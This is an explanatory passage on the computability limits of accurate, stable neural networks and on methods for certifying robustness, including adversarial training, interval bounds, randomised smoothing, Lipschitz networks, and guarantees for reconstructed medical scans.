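Whether an algorithm can compute a network may also depend on the accuracy required. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, prove this for image reconstruction. They consider standard methods that look for an image that fits the measurements and has a small sum of absolute values. For any finite collection of measurements, a network exists that outputs an exact solution for each. They ask whether an algorithm can compute such a network given only approximations of the forward operator and the measurements.

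Suppose the scanner with two pixels measures a·x₁ + b·x₂, where a and b are both very close to 1, and the reading is 1. If a is slightly larger than b, the image with the smallest sum is almost (1, 0). If b is slightly larger, it is almost (0, 1). If the first million digits of a and b are identical, an algorithm that has read only those digits can't determine which is larger, so its output is at least about 0.71 away from the solution in one of the two cases.

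If the reading is 0.001 instead of 1, the images and the unavoidable error are also 1,000 times smaller. The barrier then affects later decimal places, and the earlier ones are easy to get right. The general theorem is more precise. For every whole number K above 2 and every number L, there is a class of problems with all of these properties:

- No algorithm can compute a network accurate to K digits for every problem in the class, and no randomised algorithm can do so with probability above 1/2.
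- Some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but there is no limit on how many training data it may need.
- Some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits using only L training data.

The training data here include increasingly precise versions of the same problem, along with approximate solutions, so "more data" can mean just more digits. The problems are also well-conditioned, so the barrier doesn't come from the noise amplification that affects many scanners.

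Colbrook and colleagues illustrated the barrier with small networks that recover 20 numbers from 19 measurements. They built one kind of network directly from an optimisation method and trained another on 8,000 examples. The table shows how far the networks' outputs were from the nearest exact solution when the inputs were accurate to about one part in a billion (2⁻³⁰).

| Digits that no algorithm can reach | Accuracy this would require | Error of the trained network | Error of the constructed network |
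|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

The errors were almost the same when the inputs were accurate only to about one part in a thousand, so better inputs didn't help. Only the proof can show that every algorithm fails, but the two kinds of network behaved as it predicts. The trained network's errors shrink by exactly the factor that separates the accuracy levels. The three classes therefore probably differ mainly in scale, like the two readings of the small scanner.

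An error in the sixth decimal place would be invisible in a medical image, but one in the first could be serious. The theorem doesn't establish which class real scans belong to. The exact solution also may not be worth finding. In the two-pixel example, an algorithm can easily find an image that fits the reading and has nearly the smallest sum. It can't identify the exact minimiser when two images are almost equally good, but the scan contains almost no evidence about which pixel is bright anyway.

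Colbrook and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute an accurate and stable network when any two sufficiently sparse images give clearly different measurements. In *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* (2022), a summary for general readers, they stress that "not all AI is inherently flawed" and that the task is to identify when it is reliable.

### Digital hardware

No algorithm can solve the sparse reconstruction problems to every accuracy when the permitted mismatch with the measurements is small, even if the inputs exclude real numbers too complicated for any program to describe. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) shows this using only computable numbers, which some program can approximate to any requested precision. It models the hardware as a Turing machine, an idealised digital computer with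 unlimited time and memory.

They also note that the limit disappears on an imaginary machine that stores and compares real numbers exactly. In the two-pixel example, such a machine would check whether a is larger than b. The limit therefore comes from the problem and digital computing together. Their proof covers only basis pursuit and lasso, two standard optimisation methods for reconstruction. They think it highly unlikely that a completely new approach would avoid the limit, but they don't rule it out.

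*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) gives a similar result for training. For a certain small network with one hidden layer, no single algorithm can find the loss-minimising weights for every data set. The result is about the weights, though, and networks with very different weights can compute almost the same function.

In practice, an engineer needs a good function and doesn't care about the exact weights. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) show in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* that no learning algorithm can exactly recover every network of a given architecture from samples of its outputs. But if the data come from such a network, an algorithm can always find one that matches them to within any chosen error. It could try all networks with rational weights until one fits, and the search must end because a suitable network exists.

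In the striped problem, requiring the data to come from a network of the given size rules out δ = 0, the case in which every algorithm fails. A search that relies on this condition would be far too slow for a real network, and a good fit at the training points alone guarantees little elsewhere. If the weights have a known bound, the guarantee extends a small distance around each training point, but the number of samples needed to cover a whole cube grows exponentially with its dimension.

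### Warnings and whole numbers

No algorithm can classify every real-valued input correctly if the possible inputs form a connected region and the label changes somewhere in it. For example, a program that has so far approximated a number as 0.000… can't determine whether the number is at least zero, because it could still be slightly negative, slightly positive or exactly zero. This difficulty disappears if the classes are separated. If one class lies between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3, the program can compare each input with 1.5.

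A program that is sometimes wrong would still be useful if it always warned of its errors. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues prove that on a connected region such warnings are possible only if some algorithm could compute the target function to the required accuracy. For example, (2/π)·arctan(x) approximates the function that equals −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, with an error below 0.1 when x is more than about 6.31 from zero. A program can confirm this for x = 7, but for a number exactly at that distance it may read digits forever without reaching an answer.

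This rules out a perfect warning system but not a cautious one. A program could refuse to answer whenever x might be within 7 of zero. It would sometimes withhold a good answer but never give a bad one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many inputs lie near the limit.

Most of these barriers disappear if the inputs, outputs and weights are whole numbers, or multiples of some fixed step. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues prove that an algorithm can then find a network that matches the training data exactly, provided the data come from a network of that kind. If the inputs are also bounded, there are only finitely many, and a program can in principle store the correct label for each one.

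However, rounding a continuous problem to a fixed step can change its answers, and no algorithm can tell in general where this has happened. This matters more for a scan, which reconstructs a patient's continuous body, than for a digital photograph, which already consists of whole numbers. For photographs, the remaining obstacle is the number of possible images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels per colour channel has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions, so a complete table of labels is computable in theory but too large to build.

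## What can be guaranteed about a trained network today?

For very smooth target functions, the practical existence theorem bounds the error before training starts. No such theorem exists for photographs and scans, so engineers have to assess a network after it is trained, either by attacking it or by proving that it resists attack. If the network classifies 70% of test images correctly under every attack tried, its measured robust accuracy is 70%, though a better attack could lower that figure. A proof, called a certificate, shows that no change to a particular image within a stated distance alters the network's answer, so it holds against any future attack within that distance. The best measured robust accuracies are far higher than the best proved ones.

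### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss near each example:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the usual training problem. In practice, for each batch of images, the computer first attacks the current network, usually with ten steps of projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. A training step then takes about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

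The ten gradient steps in adversarial training find a harmful change, but not necessarily the worst one. The training therefore gives no guarantee for any image, and researchers have to measure how well it worked. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures this with AutoAttack, sometimes supplemented by further attacks. The table lists its best entries, with two undefended networks for comparison.

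| Photographs | Largest change per number | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Best entry | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the best CIFAR-10 network on 300 million synthetic images. The ImageNet figures come from the downloadable networks that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with RobustBench, the best of which is from a December 2023 paper. That collection does not include at least one stronger result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points with a much larger network and images collected from the web, which suggests a robust accuracy of about 71%.

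In the table, the best ImageNet entry is more accurate on unaltered photographs than the undefended network, but only because it is a much larger and newer design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. On average, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the difference was 17.5 points, though most of those comparisons used a related architecture rather than the same one. The comparison included no CIFAR-10 networks newer than 2024.

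The protection also covers only the kind of change used in training. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones labelled only 22% to 39% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, because adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption.

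### How far the measured scores can be trusted

A network's accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and further attacks have already lowered some of these bounds. The network now second on the CIFAR-10 list scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a further attack reduced its score to 73.10%. Another entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

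An AutoAttack score doesn't show how much further a stronger attack could lower it, because a high score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) call this a basic limitation in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They built other sets of attacks, which look for the smallest harmful change to each image, and tested them on 13 defences. Given enough computation, these sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on ten defences when changes were limited for each number in the image separately, and on all 13 when the limit applied to the sum of the changes.

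They also found that the ranking depends on the maximum perturbation size. When they varied it, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places. A network that leads at 4/255 may therefore not be the best choice against an attacker who can change each number by up to 6/255.

### Would larger networks and more data solve it?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the results with the formula

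loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Better synthetic images reduce E. Even with perfect ones, the fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics chips. Their record network took a little over 10²¹.

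The details of an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude deserve little trust, but a small study gives the plateau some independent support. People disagreed with the original label on about 10% of the images that AutoAttack had altered, because changes of 8/255 can make a tiny picture of a horse stop looking like one. A perfect score is therefore the wrong goal. The human figure of 90% is an upper bound, since the attack was aimed at the network and one aimed at people might fool them more often.

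Adversarial training scales better for text classifiers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes using it to train language models of many sizes to recognise spam. Larger models needed more computation to push the success rate of a strong attack below 10%, but this fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of the computation used in their original training. No model reached the target when trained against a weaker attack. These are also measured results, and a stronger attack could change them.

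### Interval bounds

A certificate requires a statement about every point in a box of allowed inputs, and the cheapest way to get one is to push the whole box through the network at once. Take a network with two hidden neurons,

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which chooses class A if its output is positive. At the input (0.8, 0.4) the output is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Suppose that an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1.

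1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6.
2. ReLU leaves both ranges as they are, because they contain no negative numbers.
3. The output is at least 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and at most 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2.

The output is positive throughout the box, so the answer is certainly A. For a large network, the same calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. It requires access to the weights but no assumption about the data.

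The bounds are wider than necessary. Inside this box the output actually lies between 0.6 and 1.0. If the attacker can change each coordinate by 0.25, interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 1.7, so the certificate fails even though the output never drops below 0.3. The bound of −0.2 combines the smallest possible sum, which requires x₁ = 0.55, with the largest possible difference, which requires x₁ = 1.05, and no single input can produce both. In a deep network, this excess width grows from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

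Developers can reduce the slack by training the network to minimise the worst loss that the intervals allow, instead of the loss under an attack. This gives tight bounds but low accuracy. RobustBench lists one such network for CIFAR-10, published in 2020. It labels 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and 32.24% of images provably stay correct under every change of up to 8/255. Attacks cut its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those last two figures. For the leading network, we know only that robust accuracy is at most 73.71%. The certified network's result isn't a record, since RobustBench mostly lists defences without proofs.

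Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's answer is both correct and certified. A certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong. An engineer can compute a certificate for a new, unlabeled photograph, but must use test results to estimate the chance that the answer is right.

### Exact verifiers

A verifier can remove the slack by considering cases separately. In the example with changes of 0.25, the sum is always positive, but the difference can have either sign. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.3. Otherwise the second neuron outputs zero and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7. The output is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

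Each neuron whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases, so 60 such neurons allow about 10¹⁸ cases. Verifiers use bounds to rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but the worst-case running time is still exponential. Parameter count is a poor measure of whether a network can be verified, because a much smaller network can be too hard to verify at 8/255 even when a large one is easy in a tiny box where few signs are undecided. Exact methods don't scale to networks like the CIFAR-10 leader, which has more than 300 million parameters.

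Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, the organisers again ran every tool on standard hardware to compare speed and scalability (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

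### Randomised smoothing

Another method gives certificates for networks of any size without examining their weights. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed one, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times and outputs the class that the network predicts most often. Suppose the network predicts class A with probability p on noisy copies of an image x. The certificate depends on how far p can fall when an attacker moves the image by a vector δ of length r.

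1. At any noisy image z, compare the probability density of the noise around x + δ with that around x. The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance.
2. Class A therefore loses most if its region consists of the points where the ratio is smallest. That region is everything up to some distance c in the direction of δ, bounded by a flat surface.
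3. The region must have probability p under the original noise, so c = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.
4. After the move, the region's probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This is above one half, and A still wins, as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. Here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guarantee, but only for the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes it as the strongest known radius for changes limited by their total length.

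The engineer estimates p from samples and accepts a small risk of error. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the label A, then p is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.62. With 100,000 copies that all agree, the radius rises only to 0.95.

The radius would have to be 1.7 to cover every change within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. With σ = 0.25, that would take about four trillion evaluations per image. A larger σ needs far fewer evaluations, but the network then has to recognise much noisier images.

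A radius of 0.58 also guarantees that the prediction stays the same if every number in an image of n numbers changes by up to 0.58/√n. That is 2.7 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, but less than half a level on an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 numbers.

### Networks that cannot stretch

A network has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance r changes its list of scores by a distance of at most K·r. The gap between any two scores then changes by at most √2·K·r, so if the top score leads by m, the answer can't change within a distance of m/(√2·K). Once K is known, computing this certificate takes a single forward pass, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes.

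For an ordinary network, K is hard to compute, but multiplying together each layer's largest stretching factor gives an easy upper bound. For twenty layers that each stretch by up to 1.5, that bound is about 3,300, which makes the certified distance tiny. Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can stretch its input, and train them to produce large leads.

A small Lipschitz constant K is not enough unless the lead is large relative to K. Bastounis and colleagues point out that multiplying a network's output by a tiny number makes its Lipschitz constant tiny without changing any thresholded answer. The certificate does not change, because the lead shrinks by the same factor.

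The restriction on stretching lowers accuracy. The table lists earlier networks of this kind, with figures from *LipNeXt* (2026). Its last column gives certified accuracy for changes of total length up to 108/255, or about 0.42.

| Photographs | Network | Parameters | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL X-Large | 236 million | 47.8% | 22.2% |
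| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 83 million | 40.9% | 8.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 12.1% |

*LipNeXt* extends the approach to networks with more than a billion parameters, so size is no longer the obstacle for this type of certificate. It improves on nearly all earlier results, although AOL still has higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this distance. When the LipNeXt networks were made even larger and trained on extra synthetic data, their accuracy on unaltered images rose but their certified accuracy fell.

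### Could a certifiable network be accurate?

Networks that can be certified with interval bounds are able to represent good classifiers, despite the low accuracy of certified networks. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on any box in the region are within the tolerance of the function's smallest and largest values on that box. If the box is a single point, this reduces to the universal approximation theorem.

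Their theorem is possible because the bounds depend on how a network computes a function, and different networks can compute the same one. When x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are both positive, the two-neuron network above gives the same outputs as

ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Interval arithmetic on this version gives an output range of 0.2 to 1.3 for changes of up to 0.25 around (0.8, 0.4), and the certificate that failed before now succeeds.

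It still fails for changes between 0.3 and 0.4, where the answer is stable. Some such failures are unavoidable. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any network that classifies just three points, interval arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about the network's behaviour around them. This is compatible with the other theorem, which allows a tolerance and lets us choose the network afterwards. Here the network is fixed first, and the unproved statement holds with no margin.

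Like the classical theorem, the existence theorem doesn't provide a way to find the network from examples. Computing tight intervals is also NP-hard for some problems, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist for those cases. The theorem does show that the accuracy lost in certified training is avoidable in principle.

### Guarantees for reconstructed scans

A certificate of stability would be of limited use for a scan, since a perfectly stable method can still invent a tumour. What an engineer can guarantee is agreement with the measurements. Suppose that a network outputs the image x̂ from measurements y, and that the forward operator A is linear and known. Data consistency replaces the output with

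x̂ + A⁺(y − Ax̂),

where A⁺, the pseudo-inverse, turns a mismatch in the measurements into the smallest image that explains it. For undersampled MRI, this means overwriting the network's values for the recorded wave patterns with the recorded ones and leaving the others alone.

Suppose the scanner that measures only the sum of two pixels reads 1, and the network outputs (0.9, 0.3), which sums to 1.2. Data consistency subtracts 0.1 from each pixel and gives (0.8, 0.2). If the true image is (0, 1), the error changes from (0.9, −0.7) to (0.8, −0.8). The correction removes exactly the part of the error that the scanner can detect. The rest lies in the null space, so it does not affect the reading.

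Without noise, the correction can never increase the error, and it takes little computation. With noise, the correction copies the noise into the image, and A⁺ amplifies it in components that the scanner registers only faintly. A wrong model of the scanner causes similar errors. For the null space, estimates of the smallest possible hallucination can show that a scanner setting is risky, but not that it is safe.

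Uncertainty estimates are meant to mark the doubtful parts of an image. Oala and colleagues proposed training two extra networks, one for a lower and one for an upper limit on every pixel. Their construction ensures that the limits always enclose the reconstruction network's output. Whether they also enclose the patient's true image depends on the training data and on how well training worked.

The best such limits can be impossible to compute. If the training set contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the reading 1, the limits at that reading should run from 0 to 1 for each pixel. If rounding turns the two readings into slightly different numbers, the computer treats them as two unambiguous examples and reports no uncertainty. Rounding can also make two different readings equal, and the computer then reports uncertainty where there is none. For any linear scanner that measures something but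 has a null space, there are collections of training sets on which no algorithm working from rounded data, even a randomised one, always comes close to the best limits. As with the other computability results, nobody has shown that real scans belong to such a collection.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how good the network is. Suppose a hospital has 99 patients with both a fast and a full scan, and a network that predicts an uncertainty for each pixel. For each patient, the hospital divides the error at every pixel by the predicted uncertainty and records the largest result. It takes the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers and multiplies all future uncertainties by it. If the next patient comes from the same population, that patient's number is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore exceeds the chosen value with probability at most 10%, so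 the error at every pixel is within the scaled uncertainty at least 90% of the time.

This guarantee is an average over patients, so a method can satisfy it and still miss every rare case. For example, if 90% of images are (1, 0) and the rest are (0, 1), a method that always reports (1, 0) with no uncertainty satisfies a 90% guarantee. A new scanner or a different group of patients breaks the assumption behind the proof. The hospital can ask for a separate guarantee for patients with one type of tumour, but this requires full scans of at least nine such patients for 90% coverage and at least 999 for 99.9%.
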